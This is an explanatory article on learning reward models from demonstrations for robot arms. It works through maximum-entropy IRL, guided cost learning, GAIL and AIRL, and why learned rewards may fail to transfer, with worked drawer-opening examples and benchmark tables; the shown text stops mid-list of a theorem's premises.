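# Learning reward models from demonstrations for robot manipulation, and how adversarial inverse reinforcement learning fails

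## Rewards, demonstrations and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an expert to infer a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is near-optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. A robot arm can learn by trial and error only if something scores its attempts, and for many everyday tasks the scoring rule is hard to write down. IRL is one branch of imitation learning, which trains machines from demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides that field into methods that replicate the demonstrated behaviour directly and methods that learn the hidden objective behind it. Researchers use both because a person can often show a task more easily than program it.

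Demonstrations are expensive, though. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, name the high cost of collecting data on physical robots as a main reason why robot learning has not yet shown the reliable gains from scale seen in language and vision. A reward model therefore has to be learned from only a few dozen recordings.

### What trial-and-error learning needs

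A robot arm is in front of a cabinet with three stacked drawers and is told to open the middle one. The state s is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the arm's joint angles and speeds, the gripper's position, and how far each drawer is open. The action a is what the controller commands at one time step, such as a torque at each joint. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′. The robot normally does not know the dynamics, which include the friction of the drawer runners and the slip of metal under rubber fingertips. A policy π(a | s) is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

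*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rest of the standard vocabulary. The reward r(s, a) scores a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for opening the drawer adds about 0.55 to the return if the drawer opens at step 60 and about 0.40 at step 90, so a policy that opens it sooner gets a higher return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a given policy from state s onwards. When the gripper is closed firmly on the handle of a shut drawer, there may have been no reward yet, but the value of that state is high because a short pull will open the drawer. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected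 return. Control engineers often work with a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

The simplest reward r for the drawer task is 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This is correct but nearly useless for training an arm from scratch, because its random motions will almost never pull a drawer open and nearly every rollout (one recorded attempt by the policy in training) will score zero. A bonus for bringing the gripper near the handle helps the arm get started, but an arm that hovers there collects the bonus at every step and may earn more than one that pulls and slips. A term for drawer movement requires a sensor or camera to measure it, and if the term counts any drawer, opening the top one earns the full reward. Designers then add penalties for force, speed and collisions, and have to choose a weight for each.

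Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to weigh desirable things against each other. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit mistakes in the weights. On a physical robot, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, found that their handwritten cost for putting a plate into a dish rack produced fast, overly aggressive motion that cracked a plate.

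### Copying the actions, and drifting away

Behaviour cloning is one way to learn from demonstrations without a reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs, and it needs no practice on the robot.

A cloned policy can drift away from the states in its demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator's gripper always arrives within a centimetre of the middle handle, and the cloned policy lands two centimetres high. No recording shows what to do from there, so the policy extrapolates, its next action takes the gripper further from the data, and the arm may finish with its fingers round the wrong handle. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and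 each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. On some problems the excess does grow that fast. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, whereas errors that did not compound would add up to 0.1.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. With DAgger, the excess cost grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately. An expert who can recover from a misplaced gripper within a few steps keeps u small. If the mistake is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. This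 is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which found that without further assumptions no algorithm beats quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

The problem is worse for robots than the quadratic bound suggests, because torques and positions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations can have an error that exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. In a simulation of the system they built for the proof, sending zero commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better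 by the end, because its errors did not accumulate.

Spread-out demonstrations help with this problem, and so do less simple policies, such as those that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking). Why chunking works is still under discussion. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) credits the prediction of actions from past states, since a policy that chooses a new action at every step, but from older observations, performs comparably.

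The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers IRL if the learner never interacts with the environment, so inferring a reward does not fix drift by itself. When IRL does fix drift, it is because the reward lets the learner practice in the environment.

### What a reward promises that a copy does not

The first potential benefit of IRL is that training can go beyond the states in the demonstrations. Given a reward function, the arm can attempt the task, end up two centimetres too high, observe the result, and learn a correction that no demonstrator showed.

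The second is reuse. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but doesn't learn what to do at junctions the expert never passed, whereas a learner that infers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. Osa and colleagues cite a walking robot whose footstep planner generalised to different terrain because its designers had recovered the planner's cost function from demonstrations. In the drawer task, if somebody moves the cabinet half a metre or fits a different arm, the demonstrated torques will be wrong, but the goal is still an open middle drawer, and the arm can train on it again.

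Both promises depend on recovering something close to the right reward, but the demonstrations do not determine it uniquely. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. A usable method therefore needs a principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. It also has to allow for mistakes by human demonstrators, which violate a strict assumption of optimality.

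### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the principle that most later work builds on. They described each trajectory by counts of features (in their case, miles of each type of road and turns of each kind) and asked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average counts match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. That distribution has an exponential form. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory, leaving out the discount for brevity. Then

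p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely, so a fumbled demonstration has a low probability but not zero. When the dynamics are random, the formula also includes the probability of each transition. This version is an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justified by assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

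Learning the reward now means choosing its parameters θ (feature weights, or the weights of a neural network) so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible. Since log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z, the average log-likelihood of N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) − log Z.

To climb it one needs the gradient, the direction in which to change θ. The first term is easy. For the second, differentiating the logarithm gives

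∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(R(τ)) ∇R(τ) = Σ p(τ) ∇R(τ),

which is just the average of ∇R over trajectories drawn from the model itself. So

∇L(θ) = (average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R over trajectories the current reward would produce).

Learning raises the reward of what the expert did and lowers the reward of what an agent following the current reward would do. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward changes the expert's and the agent's averages equally and gains nothing, so the reward can improve only by separating the expert's behaviour from the alternatives. Learning stops when the two averages agree.

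Suppose a simplified version of the cabinet has three trajectories, each opening a different drawer, and the reward has one weight per drawer, all starting at zero. The model then opens each drawer a third of the time, while the expert always opens the middle one. The gradient is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for the middle weight and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for each of the others. After one step of size 1, the model opens the middle drawer about 58 per cent of the time. Further steps bring it closer to 100 per cent, but no finite weights reach it, so the weights keep growing in magnitude. Even this simple reward needs something to limit it, and a neural network has far more freedom to diverge than three weights do.

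Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its most likely route matched 79 per cent of the distance of held-out trips, compared with 75 per cent for another IRL method and 72 per cent for the fastest route.

### Why a robot needs a policy to compute the sum

Z and the average that comes from it are hard to compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Instead of listing every path, Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible end states and adds up the contributions state by state. This was feasible on their road network of over 300,000 states because the states were discrete and the map was known.

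A robot arm's state space is too large to enumerate. Dividing each of its seven joint angles and seven joint speeds into just ten coarse bins gives 10¹⁴ states, without counting the states of objects such as a drawer. The backward pass also needs the dynamics, which are unknown for a hand pulling on a handle.

The remaining option is to estimate the normaliser Z by sampling. Given trajectories drawn from a distribution q, we can average exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) over them, where dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often q produces each trajectory. The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. High-reward trajectories make up nearly all of Z, and random motions almost never produce one. The best q is proportional to exp(R(τ)), but computing its density requires Z.

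Reinforcement learning can approximate that exponential distribution, because a policy trained to maximise expected reward plus its own entropy tends towards it. Training alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward, using the policy's rollouts to estimate the second half of the gradient. The policy is the final product, but during training its rollouts also show where the reward is too high.

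### Guided cost learning on a real arm

Finn and colleagues built this loop and ran it on a PR2, a research robot with seven-jointed arms. Robots had learned from inferred rewards before, for example in a ball-in-a-cup game, but with hand-designed features or a fixed source of samples. Their method, guided cost learning, combined unknown dynamics, direct torque control and a neural-network cost that took the robot's state as input without hand-designed features. In each round, the robot runs its current controller and adds the rollouts to a pool of samples. The cost network then takes gradient steps on the pool and the demonstrations, and the controller improves against the new cost, with a limit on how far it may change at once. Earlier methods solved the whole control problem again for every candidate cost, whereas guided cost learning updates the cost during the policy search.

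The two real tasks each lasted five seconds, or 100 time steps. In one, the arm placed a plate gently into a given slot of a dish rack. In the other, it poured almonds from one cup into another. It could locate the second cup only through visual features learned from camera images. People guided the arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, estimates Z without adapting its samples to the cost function.

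| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine (simpler) cost | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In the pouring task, Finn and colleagues measured success as the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. The robot needed only about 75 to 130 sampled rollouts to learn each neural-network cost function.

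The network could not find a usable cost unaided, so Finn and colleagues added two regularisers, penalties that discourage implausible solutions. The first penalises changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory, so that the cost changes at a locally steady rate. The second encourages the cost to fall as a demonstration proceeds, on the assumption that an expert makes steady progress towards the goal. In simulation, removing the first made results worse in every setting and left the arm unable to push a peg into its hole, while the second helped in three of four settings. Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the sample pool, because otherwise the objective frequently became unbounded. An attempt to learn the cost from raw pixels failed.

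The last column of the table gives mixed evidence on whether a learned cost can be reused. The dish-rack cost did support new training, though the test slot lay between slots that the demonstrators had used. On pouring, a policy trained while the cost was still adapting did well, but one trained from scratch on the finished cost got about a third of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and suggested that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, but it gives up much of what distinguished IRL from cloning.

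In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) judged that the method had relied on domain-specific regularisation and was inefficient because it handled whole trajectories at once. Their alternative derives the reward from a classifier that distinguishes the expert's steps from the policy's. It still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, and it raises three questions that the PR2 experiments leave open. The first is whether the data determine the reward, since 30 recordings of a middle drawer opening may fit a reward based on the drawer, the gripper's height or the arm's path. The second is whether training settles, since each change to the reward changes the policy, which in turn changes the data used to learn the reward. The third is whether the finished reward still works when a new policy is fully optimised against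 it, or fails as in the almond experiment.

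## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: a classifier used as the reward

Adversarial IRL replaces the intractable sum Z with a classification problem. A discriminator, usually a neural network, takes one state-action pair at a time and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrations rather than the policy's rollouts. Pairs typical of the expert receive a high reward, and training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in guided cost learning. The scheme comes from image generation, where Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce images while another learned to distinguish them from real ones.

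### From a classifier to a density ratio

Write ρ_E(s, a) for the expert's visitation distribution, meaning how often the expert meets state s and takes action a there, and ρ_π(s, a) for the policy's. Training pushes D up on expert pairs and down on policy pairs by maximising

(average of log D over expert pairs) + (average of log(1 − D) over policy pairs).

A given pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to this total. The contribution is largest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which happens when ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D). Solving for D gives the ideal discriminator, a result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for any two distributions:

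D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator, so

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

Suppose the gripper is in front of the middle drawer and can grasp the handle from above or from the side. The expert grasps from above 75 per cent of the time, and the untrained policy does so 25 per cent of the time. The expert therefore grasps from above three times as often as the policy, so D is 0.75 and the reward is ln 3, about 1.10. For grasping from the side, the ratio is one third, D is 0.25, and the reward is about −1.10. Once the policy grasps from above as often as the expert does, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both actions.

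This reward measures how much more often the expert takes an action than the policy does, not how good the action is. If every demonstrator nudges the cabinet before pulling, nudging earns a positive reward as long as the policy does it less often than they did.

The identity also requires the discriminator to see equal numbers of expert and policy samples, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. With 3,000 expert steps and 30,000 policy steps, every reward shifts by ln 0.1, or about −2.30, and the grasp from above scores −1.20 instead of 1.10. More seriously, the ideal D is undefined for pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits. A neural network still outputs a number for these pairs, but the training objective doesn't determine it.

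### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the discriminator to imitation learning. They observed that researchers often judge an IRL method only by the policy it produces, and questioned the need to learn a cost function first. Their main theorem shows that running IRL with a penalty on the cost function, and then reinforcement learning on the result, gives the policy whose visitation distribution is closest to the expert's, with a bonus for entropy. The choice of penalty determines how closeness is measured.

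With no penalty, the policy must match the expert's visitation exactly. An exact match is useless with a few dozen recordings, because almost every state-action pair has a recorded frequency of zero and the policy would have to avoid all of them. Restricting the cost to a weighted sum of chosen features, as Abbeel and Ng did, makes large problems manageable but fails if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty between these extremes. It leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The best score a discriminator can reach on the classification objective above equals this divergence, up to a constant. Training the discriminator therefore estimates the distance between policy and expert, and training the policy reduces it.

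The algorithm repeatedly collects rollouts, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one policy step with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "expert". Unlike the log ratio, this reward is always positive.

Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a 3D humanoid run, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, the policy almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60 per cent. The exception, which is relevant to manipulation, was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed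 arm moves its tip to a target. On that task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method.

The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but not the amount of interaction with the environment. It needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. That many steps is practical in simulation but hard to collect on a physical arm.

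### Building a reward into the discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning does not produce a reusable reward. At its optimum, the discriminator D outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which, as Fu and colleagues note, makes it unsuitable as a reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to keep a reward inside the discriminator.

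An ordinary discriminator estimates a ratio of two unknown densities. In imitation learning, however, one of the two is available, because the policy is a network that outputs action probabilities. Finn and colleagues inserted the policy's density into the formula for the ideal discriminator and used the maximum-entropy model for the expert's:

D(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), with p̂(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

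Here τ is a whole trajectory, R(τ) is its learned total reward, and q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces it. Both densities contain the same unknown state-transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio, so calculating it requires only the action probabilities.

Training this classifier turns out to be the same as guided cost learning, the method of the PR2 experiments:

- The value of Z that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the normaliser.
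- The gradient for the reward's parameters equals the maximum-entropy gradient, provided that the importance weights are held fixed while differentiating.
- The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), works out to R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Since Z is fixed during the policy update, the policy maximises the learned reward plus its own entropy.

The classifier also trains on equal parts demonstrations and rollouts, so the sample pool includes the demonstrations without a separate step to add them.

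The reward inside this discriminator need not vanish as the policy improves, because the discriminator is ideal when p̂ equals the expert's density, whatever the policy is. Finn and colleagues suggested that this might make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical.

In practice, whole trajectories are too easy to classify. Suppose the expert is only 10 per cent more likely than the policy to take each of the 100 actions in a demonstration. For a single action the ideal D is 0.52, so the classes are nearly indistinguishable. Over the whole trajectory the likelihood ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800, and D is 0.9999. The discriminator also has few examples, because 30 demonstrations of 100 steps contain 3,000 expert steps but only 30 expert trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory version, the discriminator easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning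 signal.

### AIRL: one step at a time

Fu and colleagues therefore applied the same construction to single steps. The AIRL discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where f is a neural network and π(a | s) is the current policy's probability for the action. Discriminator training changes only f. The loop is:

1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts.
2. Train f by logistic regression, so that D is high on steps from the demonstrations and low on steps from the rollouts.
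3. Give each rollout step the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy on that reward, with any reinforcement learning method, and return to step 1.

The two logarithms in step 3 have the same denominator, which cancels:

log D − log(1 − D) = log [exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)] − log [π / (exp(f) + π)] = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy, so a policy trained on this reward maximises f plus entropy. Here f corresponds to the reward in the maximum-entropy model.

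In the grasping example, the ideal discriminator has exp(f) = 0.75 for "above" and 0.25 for "side", since 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75 and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. These are the expert's action probabilities. The policy that maximises f plus entropy chooses each action in proportion to exp(f), so a full policy update reproduces the expert's mix of grasps. If the rewards stayed fixed at +1.10 and −1.10 while the policy trained, the best policy would always grasp from above, which the expert does only 75% of the time.

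A task with many steps adds a complication. Substituting the ideal discriminator into AIRL's formula gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)),

where π_E is the expert's policy and ρ(s) is how often each party visits the state. The second term raises the score of every action in states that the policy visits too rarely. It disappears when the policy visits states as often as the expert does, and what remains is f = log π_E(a | s), the expert's log-probability.

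If the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, this log-probability is also the expert's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value, with future entropy counted in both. At the optimum, the grasp from above scores ln 0.75, or −0.29, and the grasp from the side scores ln 0.25, or −1.39. These scores reflect what the expert would do with that arm and that cabinet, and they do not separate the goal of opening the drawer from the way to achieve it. Fu and colleagues called such a reward entangled and proposed a second form of f containing a reward that depends only on the state.

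### What the proof assumes

The identity log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π follows from algebra and holds throughout training, for any f and any policy. The result f = log π_E holds only when the discriminator is fully trained and the policy already matches the expert, so it describes the end point of training but doesn't show that training reaches it.

Fu and colleagues also argued that each discriminator update follows the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL if the policy is optimal for the current f. This would make AIRL a true IRL method throughout training. Arenz and Neumann found that an optimal policy is not enough, and that the two gradients are the same only after convergence, when the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly.

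The grasping example bears them out. Let f start at 0 for both grasps. The optimal policy for this f chooses each grasp half the time, and the expert still prefers "above" by 75 to 25. The maximum-entropy gradient is the expert's frequency minus the policy's, which is +0.25 for "above" and −0.25 for "side". Differentiating AIRL's objective gives a different rule:

(expert's frequency) × (1 − D) − (policy's frequency) × D.

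With exp(f) = 1 and π = 0.5, D is 2/3 for both grasps. The gradient is then 0.75/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = −0.08 for "above" and 0.25/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = −0.25 for "side". AIRL lowers the score even of "above", the grasp that the expert prefers, because the two values of exp(f) add up to 2, whereas probabilities must add up to 1. The discriminator corrects that error while it learns the preference. The preference still changes in the right direction, because "side" falls further than "above", but the gap widens at a third of the maximum-entropy rate.

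If f starts at ln 0.5 instead, D is 0.5 and the gradients are +0.125 and −0.125, exactly half the maximum-entropy values. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that the gradients agree, up to the factor of one half, if f is already the advantage function of some reward, the policy is optimal for that reward, the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. It adds that f may never be an advantage function during training, so the theorem gives an intuition for why AIRL often works but does not prove that it converges.

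Arenz and Neumann offered a different justification, which treats AIRL as hardly adversarial and is stronger in one respect. They showed that AIRL reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that heavily penalises the policy for doing things the expert rarely does. Given an ideal discriminator, any policy that scores better than its predecessor on f plus entropy is also closer to the expert, however large the update. The convergence proof for ordinary adversarial networks requires small updates. AIRL does not need them because the term −log π changes with the policy during the update, which is also why the policy in the grasping example did not overshoot.

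The proof still assumes an ideal discriminator, and in practice this is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would overfit. With a few dozen demonstrations, a network can classify well by memorising them, and its output is then no longer the density ratio the proof relies on. Stopping training early avoids some of the memorising but leaves the ratio only partly learned.

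The trajectory formula has a further problem when dynamics are random, because a large enough reward can outweigh a transition's low probability. In the *Primer*'s example, a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The formula weights the lucky outcome as if it were certain but had a reward lower by ln 2, about 0.69. It therefore predicts that an agent may take the shortcut even though the safe path has the higher expected return. If a gripper sometimes slips, a reward fitted this way can misrepresent what the demonstrator was avoiding. The derivation of AIRL's step-by-step form allows for randomness, but its main guarantees still assume deterministic dynamics.

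### Four simulated benchmarks

Fu and colleagues compared the three methods on four standard simulated tasks. Pendulum is a small balancing problem, and the other three involve moving a simulated four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Each method received 50 demonstrations. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
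|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL scores higher on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, and generative adversarial imitation scores higher on Ant and Swimmer. With five runs and no reported spread, this is a tie. This result answered a common objection to IRL, that learning a reward first is an unnecessary step that reduces performance. The trajectory-level method came reasonably close to both only on Pendulum. On Swimmer it scored about the same as random actions (−11.5).

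These conditions were favourable. The demonstrations came from a neural network that Fu and colleagues had trained with TRPO on the true reward, so they were more consistent than a person's would be. The policies were also trained in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, which Fu and colleagues compared to testing on the training set. Their separate tests of the state-only reward in altered environments show more directly whether the learned reward is correct. None of the four tasks requires grasping or moving an object.

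### Adversarial rewards on robot arms

Recent evidence from robot arms is more mixed than the benchmarks suggest. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) credits adversarial imitation with learning pick-and-place and assembly, and describes the discriminator as a source of robust and stable reward. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) uses the discriminator more narrowly. It adds adversarial motion priors, which reward motion resembling recorded examples, to ordinary reinforcement learning. After the policy was trained in simulation, a real arm performed the task with smooth, human-like motion. Because the adversarial part shapes the style of the movement, this success does not show that a discriminator alone can teach the task.

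Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) rely more on the learned reward in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Their robot arms learned from camera images without pretraining, simulation, a handwritten reward or the demonstrator's actions. A Franka arm learned to push a block and to put a mug on a plate, and a Kinova arm learned pick-and-place, in under 40 minutes of training. Earlier IRL methods could need thousands of rollouts.

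MPAIL2 still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but changes most of the rest of the method. Its reward network maximises its average output on demonstrations minus its average output on the robot's own experience, with a gradient penalty to restrain it, rather than acting as a probabilistic classifier. The same difference of averages appears in the maximum-entropy gradient. The network trains on all the robot's past experience, not just the latest rollouts. The robot also learns a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and uses it to plan. It samples many short action sequences, scores them with the learned reward and value, and favours those that score highest.

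The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. "Best" is the most successful saved version of each run, and "last" is the final one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Without planning, best | Without planning, last | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block push | 100 | 62 | 64 | 34 | 94 |
| Pick-and-place | 82 | 68 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Mug on plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 34 |

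Unlike MPAIL2, the cloning baseline had access to the demonstrator's actions. On pick-and-place, MPAIL2 gained its advantage through practice. Early in training, it missed the object and continued the demonstrated motion anyway, as the baseline did. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp, the kind of correction IRL is meant to produce.

The gap between the "best" and "last" versions weakens the result. Han and colleagues chose the best version afterwards by measuring success, but someone with only the learned reward would not know when to stop training. On block pushing, the last version did considerably worse than cloning. A fall from 100 to 62 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the survey's description of the reward as stable.

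Han and colleagues adapted AIRL to observations without actions and added their own improvements where they could, but it had so little success in simulation that they did not run it on the arms. They did run discriminator-actor-critic, a related method that reuses old experience but has no world model. It learned to reach towards the object but scored zero on every task. AIRL's weakness in this comparison was its inefficient use of data. It discards old rollouts after each update, which suits a simulator that can supply millions of steps but not an arm with 40 minutes to practise.

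Han and colleagues also tested whether training on one task helps with another. An arm that had learned to push a block in one direction learned the opposite direction in 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from scratch, and reached a similar success rate (90 per cent, against 88 per cent from scratch). For pick-and-place in a new direction, starting from the earlier networks raised the best success rate from 53 to 94 per cent. All the networks carried over, including the world model, and the reward kept training on the new task. The gain therefore shows that experience transfers, but not that the reward learned on the first task was correct for the second.

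## Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and which survive a change of environment

Infinitely many reward functions fit the demonstrations from a single environment. All of them make the expert's behaviour optimal there, so the ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in that environment. When the environment changes, some of these rewards still lead the robot to open a drawer, while others make the arm repeat motions that no longer work.

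### Shaping

Let the potential Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state s′ minus the potential of the current one:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policy, and Fu and colleagues build their analysis on this result. The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. If the potential Φ is zero once the task has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of those trajectories does not change.

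For example, let the potential be 10 while the gripper touches the drawer handle and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The arm gains 9.9 on touching the handle and loses 0.1 for each further step it stays there. If it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 9.9, so it gains nothing overall. With a plain bonus for each step touching the handle, it would profit from staying.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added term preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. Knowing the dynamics does not remove the ambiguity, however. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an observer who knows the dynamics and the expert's policy π_E exactly, where the expert maximises reward plus entropy. They proved that for any function v(s) whatsoever, exactly one reward makes π_E optimal and v its value function. With an entropy weight of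 1, that reward is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over next states).

Many rewards fit the same policy because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward has 500 entries, but the policy has only four independent probabilities per state, or 400 in total. This leaves one free number, v(s), for each state. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term, averaged over next states. More demonstrations improve the estimate of π_E but give no information about v.

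Setting v to zero gives f = log π_E, the reward that AIRL's basic discriminator reaches at the end of training. This reward is a valid member of the family, but it counts all the later consequences the expert took into account when choosing an action as immediate reward for that action.

### A blocked route

Suppose a gripper can pass a post on the left and reach the drawer handle in two steps, or pass it on the right and take three. The reward is 1 on reaching the handle, and γ is 0.9. Going left returns 0.90 and going right returns 0.81, so the expert goes left. Ignoring entropy, going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09. Every later step on either route has an advantage of 0.

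Now somebody blocks the left side, so a gripper moving left stays where it is. The table shows the returns under three rewards that all fit the original demonstrations.

| Reward | Pushing at the barrier forever | Going round on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on reaching the handle | 0 | 0.81 |
| Learned advantage of each state and action | 0 | −0.09 |
| Goal reward plus shaping, using the actual next state | −0.90 | −0.09 |

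A robot that maximises the learned advantage pushes at the barrier, because 0 is more than −0.09. The goal reward sends it right.

The last row shows that shaping is not harmful in itself. The shaped reward uses the old value function as its potential, and the robot still goes right because shaping lowers both returns by 0.90. The learned advantage fails because it depends only on the state and the action. Its score for "left" includes the value of the state that "left" used to lead to, and that score stays the same when the action leads somewhere else.

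### AIRL's argument for a state-only reward

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward also depends only on the state.
3. In the training environment, the learned reward gives every action the same advantage as the true reward does.
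4. The training dynamics are decomposable, as defined below.

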